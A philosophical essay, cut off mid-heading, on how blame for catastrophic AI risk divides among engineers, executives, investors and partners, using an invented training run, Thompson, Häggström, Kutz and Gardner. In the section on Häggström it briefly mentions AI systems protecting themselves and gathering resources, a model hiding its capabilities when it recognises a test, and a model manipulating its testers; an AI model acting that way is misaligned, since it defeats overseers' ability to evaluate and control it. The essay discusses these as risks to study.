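# Complicity and shares of blame among engineers, executives and investors in frontier AI firms

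## Who does what in a frontier AI firm, and why blame is hard to divide

A frontier AI firm trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The firms themselves say this work carries catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. About 5,300 people worked at Anthropic at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figure from the same filing. Few of them decide whether to train a model. People and companies outside the firm supply its money and computers.

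Philosophers use "complicity" to mean a person's responsibility for their connection to a wrong that someone else committed. People disagree about whether building frontier AI is wrong, and if it is not, no one can be complicit in it. Any claim about how much blame an engineer or investor bears is therefore conditional on the project in question being wrong.

### The positions

Capabilities engineers make AI systems more capable, for example by writing training code or preparing data. Safety researchers try to make them less dangerous, for example by testing them for harmful behaviour or building safeguards. The same project can be both capabilities work and safety work. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, prevents some accidents and also makes the product easier to sell. Support staff, such as recruiters, accountants, lawyers and cooks, do neither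 kind of work, but the firm could not run for long without them.

The chief executive approves the large decisions about what to train and when to release it, which require judgement. Anthropic told investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can usually dismiss them.

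Early investors put in capital before the firm has much revenue. Cloud and chip partners rent or sell it the computing power it needs for training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Public shareholders buy in after the listing, often from other shareholders, in which case the firm receives none of the money. Employees with equity own part of the firm and also earn a salary.

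Some people and companies hold several of these positions at once. Google and Amazon, for example, both sell computing to Anthropic and own part of it. The size of a stake is also a poor guide to the power that comes with it. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, Google and Amazon receive non-voting shares, while a single share held for the founders as a group carries 50.1% of the voting power on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys.

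### The standing case

Real firms are too complicated to test arguments on, so an invented one helps. A frontier AI firm plans a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. An internal estimate puts the chance that the run ends in catastrophe at 2%. The chief executive can approve or stop the run, and the board can remove the chief executive. The run needs 60 engineers and 100 are willing to work on it, so it can go ahead unless more than 40 of them refuse. A safety researcher tests the system, and an investor supplies a tenth of the funding.

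All of these figures, including the 2%, are invented, and none is an estimate for an actual company. The case does not specify who has read the internal estimate, because some of the arguments about blame depend on who has.

### What "responsible" can mean

When people ask who was responsible for a disaster, they can mean at least five things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four of them: causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. The fifth is the duty to repair the damage, which the paper treats as part of legal liability. It deserves separate treatment because it can fall on people who did nothing wrong.

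Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. Causing it does not by itself make them blameworthy. Porter and colleagues count an act as a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. It need not be the main cause or even an important one. If the run in the standing case ends badly, the chief executive who approved it, the investor whose money paid for it and each engineer in a working team of 60 all meet this test.

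Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. From the first day in the job, the safety researcher has this responsibility for testing the system, whether or not anything goes wrong. Firms can also define a role badly. Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose task of delivering on time conflicts with the duty to make the product safe.

Blameworthiness is the degree to which a person deserves moral criticism for an act. If the person in the switch example had smelled gas and flipped the switch anyway, they would be to blame for the explosion, even though its physical cause would be the same.

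Legal liability can fall on only some of the people who are to blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been negligent, but as Porter and colleagues point out, she alone bore criminal liability, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division despite its well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues call someone in her position a "liability sink", meaning the person closest to the accident and often the easiest to pursue.

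The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 shows that a firm can have a duty to repair harm before blame is settled. An explosion on a rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. The US government made BP manage the clean-up and compensate the victims. Four years later, the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that investigations and lawsuits had still not entirely settled which companies and individuals were responsible for the spill. The law imposes this kind of duty more generally through vicarious liability, under which an employer owes compensation for a wrong that an employee committed.

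Compensation is of limited use when the harm is catastrophic. It comes after the harm and needs a payer, a victim who can receive the money and a court to order it, and a large enough catastrophe would leave none of these. Blameworthiness matters here partly because a person can deserve criticism for running a risk while there is still time to stop.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is open to blame for an act only if they had enough control over what they did and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents the two conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for being open to praise or blame. (Blame also needs something to blame the person for, which is why the dispute over whether the project is wrong does not go away.)

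Porter and colleagues' control condition concerns a person's own contribution to an outcome. A person meets it if they could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome, for instance because nobody was forcing them. An engineer in the standing case who could take another job next month has this kind of control, but has almost no control over whether the run happens, because 99 others are willing and the run needs only 60. People in large organisations who say "it was out of my hands" nearly always mean the outcome. They are usually right about that, but it doesn't settle whether they had control over their own contribution.

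Some philosophers think even this requirement is too strict. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, Jones decides on his own to do something, unaware that another man, Black, would have made him do it if he had wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because he acted for his own reasons and Black never intervened. Philosophers still dispute whether the example works, but if it does, "it would have happened anyway" is a weaker excuse than it sounds.

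The knowledge condition has more parts. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. Before blaming John, we would ordinarily want to know whether he was aware of what he was doing (he may have mistaken the button for a light switch), of the features that made it wrong, of what might result, and of an alternative open to him. Ignorance of one of these does not always excuse him. If he threw away the operating booklet unread, he may be to blame for his ignorance, and therefore for Mary's broken arm.

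Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's awareness of consequences must be for them to share the blame. Some require that the person foresaw the kind of event that occurred as a possibility. Others think it enough to have foreseen that someone might get hurt. The difference is small for an ordinary accident but large in the standing case, where the estimate puts the risk at 2% and may not describe how the catastrophe would unfold. On the demanding view, nearly everyone at the firm could say that they never foresaw what happened. On the looser view, anyone who has read the estimate knows enough. The looser view seems right here, because a person who accepts a 2% chance of mass death has little ground to object that they didn't foresee the mechanism.

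### The problem of many hands

These conditions are hard to apply in a large organisation. Thompson (1980), writing about governments in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Part of the difficulty is practical, because outsiders cannot find out who did what. The worse problem, for Thompson, is that even with a complete record, there may be no one who both controlled the outcome and foresaw it.

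Thompson rejected the two usual ways of assigning blame. One is to blame whoever has the most authority. According to anonymous student notes on the paper (Wikisum's *Thompson*), he replied that superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly, and that a leader who "accepts full responsibility" often does so because it cuts the inquiry short. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson (2017) objects in *Designing Responsibility* that if only the organisation is responsible, then either all its members are equally to blame or none of them is. In the report's running example, the chief executive would then be no more to blame than the payroll clerk.

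Thompson proposed judging each person separately, by asking whether their act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In the 2017 essay he adds that only the second test comes in degrees. Only people who helped cause the outcome are eligible for blame, and how much they get depends on how freely and knowingly they acted.

People in and around a frontier AI firm can offer many defences under the second test, and each of the following could be true.

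| Position | "I had no control" | "I did not know" |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer | The run had more willing engineers than it needed | I worked on one component and never saw the risk estimate |
| Safety researcher | I reported my results; the decision was not mine | My tests covered only the behaviour I thought to look for |
| Support staff | Nothing in my job bears on which models the firm trains | I had never heard of this run |
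| Chief executive | I could stop our run, but not a rival's | I relied on summaries, and the 2% was other people's guess |
| Director | I could dismiss the chief executive, not manage the project | The board saw what management put in front of it |
| Early investor | The firm had my money long before it planned this run | Nobody could have described this system when I invested |
| Cloud or chip partner | The contract bound us, and the customer chose the workload | We saw how much computing the firm used, not what it was for |
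| Public shareholder | My votes could not change the result | I knew of the risk in general, not of this run |
| Employee with equity | My shares gave me no say over the run | My shares told me nothing that my job did not |

The public shareholder's plea of ignorance is among the weaker ones in the table if the prospectus carried a warning like Anthropic's. The support worker's plea is probably the strongest. The chief executive's plea about rivals doesn't answer the standing case, which concerns this run, because the chief executive can stop it.

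Thompson argues against several of the other excuses. Ignorance does not excuse someone if it was deliberate or negligent. To be blamed for a subordinate's mistake, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, not that particular mistake. "I had no choice" generally means that all the choices were unpleasant. And if "someone else would have done it" excused one person, it would also excuse the next person in line, and so on, so nobody could be blamed.

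Blame is still hard to divide because control and knowledge rest with different people. Thompson writes that those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known, though often they should have. For example, a safety researcher might find something alarming but lack the authority to act on it, while the directors who have that authority receive a summary that leaves it out.

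He also thinks that the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis is greater than the sum of the faults that investigators can attribute to individuals. That may be true, but it is not clear why the blame for a disaster should match the harm, since a small lapse can have enormous effects.

AI development also involves companies outside the firm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of how European law handles AI systems that act on a user's behalf, finds that responsibility, control and knowledge are so scattered among the companies involved that none has a complete view of the risk. Some of these companies, such as the makers of external tools that the systems use, fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues suggesting that companies may deliberately introduce the many-hands problem, the difficulty of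 assigning blame when many people contribute, into AI supply chains.

People who build AI disagree about whether the difficulty of dividing blame excuses them. In interviews collected in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one participant described current systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with responsibility spread across the layers. Another, Divya, agreed that responsibility did not necessarily lie with any specific group, but said that only developers who knew the data pipeline could remove a system's bias. A third, Manish, said that developers cannot push responsibility onto the data. They were not discussing catastrophe, but Divya's two remarks together show how the many-hands problem looks to insiders, with nobody in particular responsible and only a few people knowing enough to act.

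Thompson proposes naming people in advance whose job is to watch how the organisation works and press for changes, so that if they fail "we will know whom to blame". These overseers have to be independent and well informed, but he admits that the two requirements conflict, because the best information tends to come from friends on the inside. He assigns responsibility in advance because searching through past decisions tends to find many people who each bear only a little of it. The standing case is easier in one respect, because somebody wrote down the 2% before the run began and the chief executive can still say no.

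## What wrong they might be contributing to

Nobody in the standing case wants a catastrophe, and none has happened by the time the chief executive has to decide about the run. The case therefore differs from typical examples of complicity, such as driving a getaway car. If the engineers and investors are complicit in anything before the run ends, the wrong must lie in going ahead with it at all.

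The leading candidate is recklessness, which here means knowingly exposing people to a serious risk without their agreement and without a good enough reason. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) accuses the leading AI companies of this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He starts with an example in which a taxi passenger is riding with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

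Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. The cases differ in three ways. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Altman had far more to gain and far more to lose. And the driver asked permission, which Altman did not. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. This is less obvious for the stakes than for the other two, since a very useful product is worth much more than five minutes.

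He does not number his premises, but the argument needs five:

1. Building ever more capable AI systems carries a real chance of killing everyone.
2. That chance is too high to be worth the benefits.
3. The people who would die have not agreed to it.
4. The companies' safety tests cannot show that the chance is small.
5. Competition explains why the companies go ahead, but does not excuse them.

He concludes that building these systems without meaningful guarantees of safety is morally impermissible.

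His case for a real chance of extinction has two parts. He thinks people can build a machine far better than any human at whatever taking over the world requires, and that it may put other goals ahead of human welfare unless its makers align its goals with human values. He thinks the first claim nearly follows from assuming that evolution left humans well short of the highest attainable intelligence and that thinking is a kind of information processing that does not need a brain. He admits that the timing is more open to debate. For the second claim, he cites theoretical arguments that almost any aim gives a capable system a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and experiments in which current systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts.

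Someone who sincerely rejects this premise will reject what follows from it, but the heads of the leading firms would find that hard to do, given their own statements. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms could worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe, even if no machine seizes control. Some of these harms emerge from the actions of many agents rather than from a single event. If a catastrophe happens this way, we should not expect to find the reckless act in a single training run.

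### How much risk is too much

People often expose strangers to risk without asking. Anyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. If imposing a risk without consent were always wrong, almost every act would be wrong, so his argument needs a limit on how large a risk people may impose without consent.

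One way to set the limit is to count expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not rest his argument on it, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions. That worry has little force in the standing case, because an estimate of 2% is not tiny. If the catastrophe were extinction, the same arithmetic would give 160 million expected deaths.

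The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. His figure covers continued AI development as a whole, so it does not defend the run in the standing case, which carries a 2% risk by itself. If every run carried a separate 2% risk, 35 of them would make a catastrophe slightly more likely than not. Häggström also warns against applying the figure to each new release.

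Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because other things threaten to wipe out humanity anyway, and AI might save people from them. People have long disputed whether benefits can justify a risk of this kind. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) contrasts maximising the net benefit of risky activities with asking what people owe to each other. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, he argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits. On that view, better software does not justify a chance of mass death, however many customers benefit. Barbara Fried (2015) doubts that critics of adding up costs and benefits have a coherent rule for risky conduct that avoids doing the same.

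The dispute makes only a limited difference here. Aaronson's benefit is itself the avoidance of harm, so Keating's priority does not rule it out. And even someone who simply adds up harms and benefits can justify the run only if it does an enormous amount of good. If the catastrophe is extinction and the only benefit on the same scale is protection from other causes of extinction, the run has to cut those other risks by more than two percentage points to come out ahead. It also has to be better than waiting. If the firm could offer the same protection in five years at half the risk, and the other dangers were unlikely to strike in the meantime, the benefits would be a reason to build the system eventually, but not to approve this run.

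A firm may also claim to lower the total risk, because less careful rivals would build the system anyway. Suppose the firm's run carries a 2% risk and a rival's would carry 3%. If the firm's run leads the rival to stay out, the total risk falls from 3% to 2%. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, it rises to about 4.9%. The claim therefore depends on whether the firm replaces its rivals or joins them, and the industry's history gives reason to doubt that it replaces them. According to Häggström, distrust of DeepMind helped to produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then produced Anthropic and xAI.

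### Consent

Häggström doubts that the medical model of consent, in which a patient can refuse a treatment, suits projects that affect everyone. He cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: if each person has a veto, no large project can go ahead, but if they don't, some people face the risk without having consented. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He wrote that, as of 2025, no such election had taken place.

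A defender of the firms could reply that elected governments have heard the warnings and let the work continue, and that hardly any technology has been put to a vote of its own. This shows that the firms have legal permission, but it is weaker evidence of consent, because voters who know little about a risk have not agreed to it by failing to object. Even a vote would not fully solve the problem, because the people who voted against the work would still not have consented.

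The lack of consent probably matters most when the risk is large. Nobody minds when strangers impose a one-in-a-trillion chance of death without asking. At 2%, the benefits would have to be very large to justify imposing the risk on someone who would have refused it.

Häggström also expects the companies' plans to cause havoc in the labour market and transform society even if they succeed. He thinks that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone. An engineer could be complicit in that wrong even if the run posed no danger to life.

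### What the estimates are worth

Häggström puts the burden of proof on the developers, who should show before release that the risk is small. He thinks their tests cannot show this, for three reasons. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A model clever enough to recognise a test could hide what it can do. And testers have to run a model to test it, which is dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people.

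These flaws show that the developers don't know how large the risk is, not that it is large, so the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. Demanding proof of safety would be unfair for an ordinary product, since almost nothing new could meet that standard. It seems fairer when the risk falls on people who can neither inspect the system nor avoid it.

Experts' opinions are a partial substitute for measurement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of 24, by dividing 100 percentage points among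 five levels of harm the risk might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

The experts gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and one in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the risks.

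| Risk | Carrying on as now | With practical mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

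These figures cover more than extinction, since a large enough financial loss also counts as catastrophic. The risks overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments define catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

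The study therefore cannot confirm or refute a figure like the 2% in the standing case. The comparison between the two scenarios is more useful. The experts believed that practical, affordable measures would remove almost half of the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities. If they are right, a firm that skips those measures is reckless even if the benefits of AI justify some risk and development should continue.

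Saeri and colleagues also asked who was responsible for addressing each risk. For most risks, the experts gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated the public and other affected people as among the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. Suppliers of computing power and data received comparatively low ratings. This is only weak evidence that the cloud and chip partners in the standing case bear little blame, because each rating combines a duty to act, the ability to act and causal influence, none of which is the same as blame. The survey also treated each developer as a single actor, so the results do not separate the chief executive from the engineers.

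### Whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm

If the run ends safely, it is not obvious what anyone has lost. Bowen (2022), in *But You Could Have Hurt Me!*, gives a simpler case. A woman goes into her sleeping housemate's room, points a revolver at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun does not fire, and she never does it again. Nearly everyone thinks she did something seriously wrong, even if the housemate never finds out. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether she also harmed the housemate.

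The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argues that being put at risk is itself a harm. People prefer not to be at risk, and on one common theory of well-being, a person is worse off when their preferences are not met. Stephen Perry objects that people can prefer almost anything, including danger, so risk would harm only those who mind it. The theory could instead count what people would prefer if they were fully informed, but John Oberdiek replies that a fully informed person would know whether the injury was going to happen, so there would be no risk left to have preferences about.

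Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer both objections. People could, for instance, know the odds without knowing the result. His own objection is that people generally want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid the harm it might cause. He gives the example of a man who wants snow so that he can ski. If it snows and the man never skis, the snow has done him no good. Similarly, a person whose wish to be safe is frustrated seems no worse off if the harm never comes.

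Oberdiek argues instead that a person put at risk loses options, which is why imposing a risk is wrong even when no injury or distress follows (reviewed in Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?*, 2013). He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps in the trap, it takes away the option of walking safely across that ground, and losing options makes a person less free to shape their own life. Bowen replies that this leaves out babies and people with advanced dementia, who cannot make autonomous choices but whom it is plainly wrong to endanger. It is also unclear which option the sleeping housemate lost.

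The trap comparison fits a frontier training run awkwardly. A walker can avoid a trap by taking another path, but the run adds the same risk of extinction to every path through life. One could therefore say that it closes no options, or that it makes every option slightly worse.

Bowen concludes that risk matters morally, but not because it is a harm. This seems right. Before anything goes wrong, the engineers in the standing case may be helping to wrong a great many people, but to say they are helping to harm them would be an exaggeration, except in the case of people who lie awake worrying about AI, since the worry is a harm. Tort law, which deals with private wrongs, makes a similar distinction. Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law. Under that rule, someone who lived through a safe run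 without noticing it would have no claim.

The size of a risk depends partly on how one describes the act that imposes it. A chief executive could make the run seem safe by calling it a software project, since almost no software project has ever killed anyone. According to Jotwell, Oberdiek argues that people have a duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to others, given the evidence. A chief executive who had read the 2% estimate could not meet that duty by choosing a more comforting category, but would not have to adopt the most frightening estimate available either.

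### When the run ends safely

Suppose two firms approve identical runs on identical evidence, each with a 2% risk. One run ends safely and the other kills a million people. Are the people at the second firm more to blame?

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in 1976 as "moral luck". In one of Nagel's examples, a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only minor negligence to regret. He drove the same way in both cases and had no control over the child's movements.

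The case for equal blame is that people deserve criticism only for what they control, and everything that anyone controlled was the same at both firms. Yet almost everybody blames a driver who kills a child more severely than an equally careless driver who hits no one. Part of the reason may be that outcomes are evidence, as when a building collapses and people learn that the builder was probably careless. But this gives no reason to blame one firm more, because both took the same risk by stipulation. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman proposes a middle position, that the unlucky person is to blame for more things, including the deaths, but is not more to blame. This seems the best answer for the two firms, and it means that the second is to blame for a million deaths while the first is no less blameworthy for having been lucky.

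Some accounts of blame and wrongdoing are hard to apply to a firm that takes a risk and gets lucky. Thompson's test is whether a person helped to cause the outcome, and after a safe run there is no bad outcome to have caused, unless the exposure to risk itself counts as one. According to Fried, most proposals that reject cost-benefit reasoning have at their core a rule against causing serious harm by breaching the duty of care. Read literally, that rule would mean the chief executive could not know whether approving the run was permissible until it was over.

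The first test of a nuclear weapon, in July 1945, was a gamble that ended safely. Some physicists on the project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström notes that physicists now know the atmosphere could not have ignited, but that the people in charge in 1945 did not know this. There would be nothing to blame them for if blame depended on the actual danger, but if it depends on the evidence they had, they may have taken an unjustified risk with everyone's life, whatever physicists learned later. The same reasoning applies to the release of GPT-5, which did not end in catastrophe.

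Many catastrophes would leave plenty of people to ask who was responsible. A disaster that killed a million people, for example, would meet the threshold in the Delphi study and leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. Extinction would leave no one, so if people blame only those whose risks turn out badly, nobody will ever express blame for causing it. The people who took the risk might still have deserved blame, as an undiscovered murderer does, but no one could tell them so or demand an explanation. People can therefore express blame only for taking the risk, either before anyone knows the result or after a run that happened to end well. A long record of safe runs would be a weak defense against that blame, since anyone able to look back on the record would find that humanity had survived every run, however dangerous the runs had been.

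## What makes a person complicit: taking part or making a causal contribution

In the standing case, the chief executive who approves the run commits whatever wrong there is in approving it. Philosophers call the person or body that commits a wrong its principal. If an organisation can act wrongly, the firm may be a principal too. The engineers and the payroll clerk approve nothing, so any blame they share must come from their connection to what the principal does. The main dispute is whether that connection has to be causal. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds that intentionally taking part in the wrong is enough. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that a person is complicit in a wrong only if they causally contributed to it.

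### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. About 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crewmen took part, according to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk Kutz gave on his book. The raid did nothing to bring victory closer, and the same number of people would have died if one plane had not flown. So each airman could truthfully say that he made no difference to the number of deaths and could not have prevented them.

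This defence relies on two principles that most people accept without noticing. Under the principle of individual difference, I am accountable for a harm only if my actions made a difference to whether it occurred. Under the principle of individual control, I am accountable only if I could have controlled whether it occurred. If either principle is true, no airman is accountable for the firestorm. Kutz rejects both. Levine doesn't think anyone should accuse the airmen of homicide, but he would consider an airman morally defective for saying that he didn't care what had happened because his own plane had no effect on the death toll.

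Kutz replaces the two principles with participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. In his example, you and I plan a picnic, and I buy the cheese while you buy the wine. I alone am the author of the cheese purchase, but we are both authors of the picnic because each of us went shopping in order to have it.

Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Lawson (2011) quotes in full in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, has two parts. The first sets out when I am accountable for what others do, which is when I intentionally participate in their wrong or in the harm they cause. The second sets out what I am accountable for, which is the harm or wrong that we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". An airman who bombed Dresden is therefore accountable for the firestorm, not only for one planeload of bombs. Kutz describes participation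 as a threshold. Everyone who crosses it is accountable in some form, but the form depends on their position and their relation to the victims.

Kutz requires only that the participants' intentions overlap, so that they aim at the same outcome or activity. The philosopher Michael Bratman has a stricter test. He thinks that people share an intention only if each knows of the other's intention and holds their own partly for that reason. This is plausible for two people going for a walk together. But as Lawson explains, Kutz worries that it would excuse employees who say they were only doing their jobs, and members of crime syndicates that keep each member ignorant of what the others do. Two engineers in the standing case could pass Kutz's test without ever having met.

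Deciding which larger project a person's work belongs to is harder. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer can say that he intends to make modules, not to arm anyone. Kutz still counts him as complicit, though less so than the vice-president in charge of sales, whose job requires her to promote the mines. Kutz also discusses Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university lab takes money from the US Defense Department for technology that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam's excuse is that she only works in the lab. According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Kutz replies that what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

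Many people at a frontier AI firm could describe their jobs narrowly. An engineer who cleans training data, for example, may think of the job as only cleaning data. On Kutz's account, thinking of it this way doesn't excuse the engineer, because the only reason to clean the data is to train the model.

### Gardner: acting through someone else

Gardner thinks that principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, and that accomplices do so by making a difference to what principals do. He starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave person refuses to take part in a lie even if the lie goes on to rule the world. The remark suggests that a wrong can come into the world "through" someone who made no difference to it, which Gardner thinks is impossible.

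This raises the question of why we need a separate category of accomplice. If I pay a hitman to shoot my enemy, I cause the death, so perhaps I am simply another killer. Gardner replies that many wrongs, including killing and torture, cannot be committed through another wrongdoer. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food has killed the child. If the parent instead fails to stop someone else from poisoning the toddler, the parent has not killed anyone but may be complicit in a killing. Gardner adds in a later paper, *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, that accomplices make different types of causal contribution.

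Gardner supports the division between principals and accomplices by distinguishing two ways a reason can be personal. Suppose he has promised to submit a paper. Only he can keep that promise, even if he keeps it by asking an assistant to send the paper. The reason to keep it is therefore personal in respect of conformity, meaning nobody else can do what it requires. It may not be personal in respect of attention. Other people can take the promise into account when they decide what to do, for example by reminding him of the deadline, and perhaps they ought to give it as much weight as he does.

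Some philosophers think each of us should care more about avoiding our own wrongs than about preventing other people's, while others, including Gardner, think we should care equally about both. Both sides can agree on who has committed which wrong. Suppose kidnappers threaten to torture a hundred people unless I torture one. If I refuse and they carry out the threat, they are the torturers, though I may still have to answer for failing to prevent what they did.

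In the standing case, only the chief executive can comply with the reason not to approve the run, since nobody else has the power to approve it. But everyone who can influence the decision should take that reason into account. A safety researcher who finds something alarming and keeps quiet may therefore be complicit without having done anything to help the run go ahead. Gardner limits this by noting that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. If we all focused on policing one another, we would probably prevent fewer wrongs than if we each watched our own conduct.

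### Help that nobody needed

The hardest cases for Gardner are those where the wrong would have happened anyway. Suppose I lend a burglar tools, and she uses them to break into a house that she could have entered without them. English law counts me as an accomplice only if my help actually helped, and Gardner agrees. If she had left the tools in her car, I would only have tried to help her, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. But she did use them, and because the burglary would have happened without me, it isn't obvious what difference I made.

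Gardner answers by comparing me with an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, someone else would. The dealer has added his own sales and prevented a competitor's. These don't cancel out, because he has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't for the competitor's. The sales he prevented could justify the ones he made, but only if preventing them was his reason for selling. Similarly, I added a burglary that I contributed to and prevented one that I had no part in, and I can't appeal to the one I prevented unless preventing it was my reason for lending the tools.

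Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that this kind of arithmetic also counts changes that have no effect on the crime. Suppose I give a murderer a red shirt, and he wears it instead of his green one. I have replaced a murder in a green shirt with a murder in a red shirt, but I have had no effect on the killing. To establish that an accomplice makes a causal difference, Gardner needs to show more than that the crime now fits a different description.

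Kutz also discusses cases in which the helper seems to have no effect. In New Zealand, a man named Larkin overheard some people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. Without telling them, he went to stand watch outside, and he ran when somebody else shouted "Cops!" The courts found that he had arrived after the burglary was over, which made him an accessory after the fact and not an accomplice. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice, even though the burglars didn't know he was there and he never warned them.

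In an Alabama case from 1894, a judge named Tally sent a telegram telling an operator not to deliver a warning to a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law were planning to kill. They killed the man, and nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but the court held that it was enough that Tally had deprived him of "a single chance of life". Kutz agrees that Tally was guilty, but thinks it is a stretch to say that he caused the death by removing a chance of escape that the victim might never have used.

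Kutz requires an act of a kind that *could* have contributed to the wrong. He applies this to the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogations after the attacks of September 2001. He holds them complicit because their advice could have made a difference, even though the government might well have gone on abusing detainees if they had refused. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher would be complicit if they approved inadequate tests for a run that the chief executive was going to authorise in any case.

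Gardner and Kutz are closer than they first appear. Both think that silently approving of a wrong isn't enough to make someone complicit, and that it is wrong to offer help that could be useful in committing one. If the help turns out to be useless, Kutz would still call it complicity, while Gardner would call it a failed attempt at complicity. The choice of label matters in criminal law, where it can decide what crime a court convicts someone of. It matters less for blame, especially if people are no more to blame when the risks they take turn out badly.

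### Objections to Kutz

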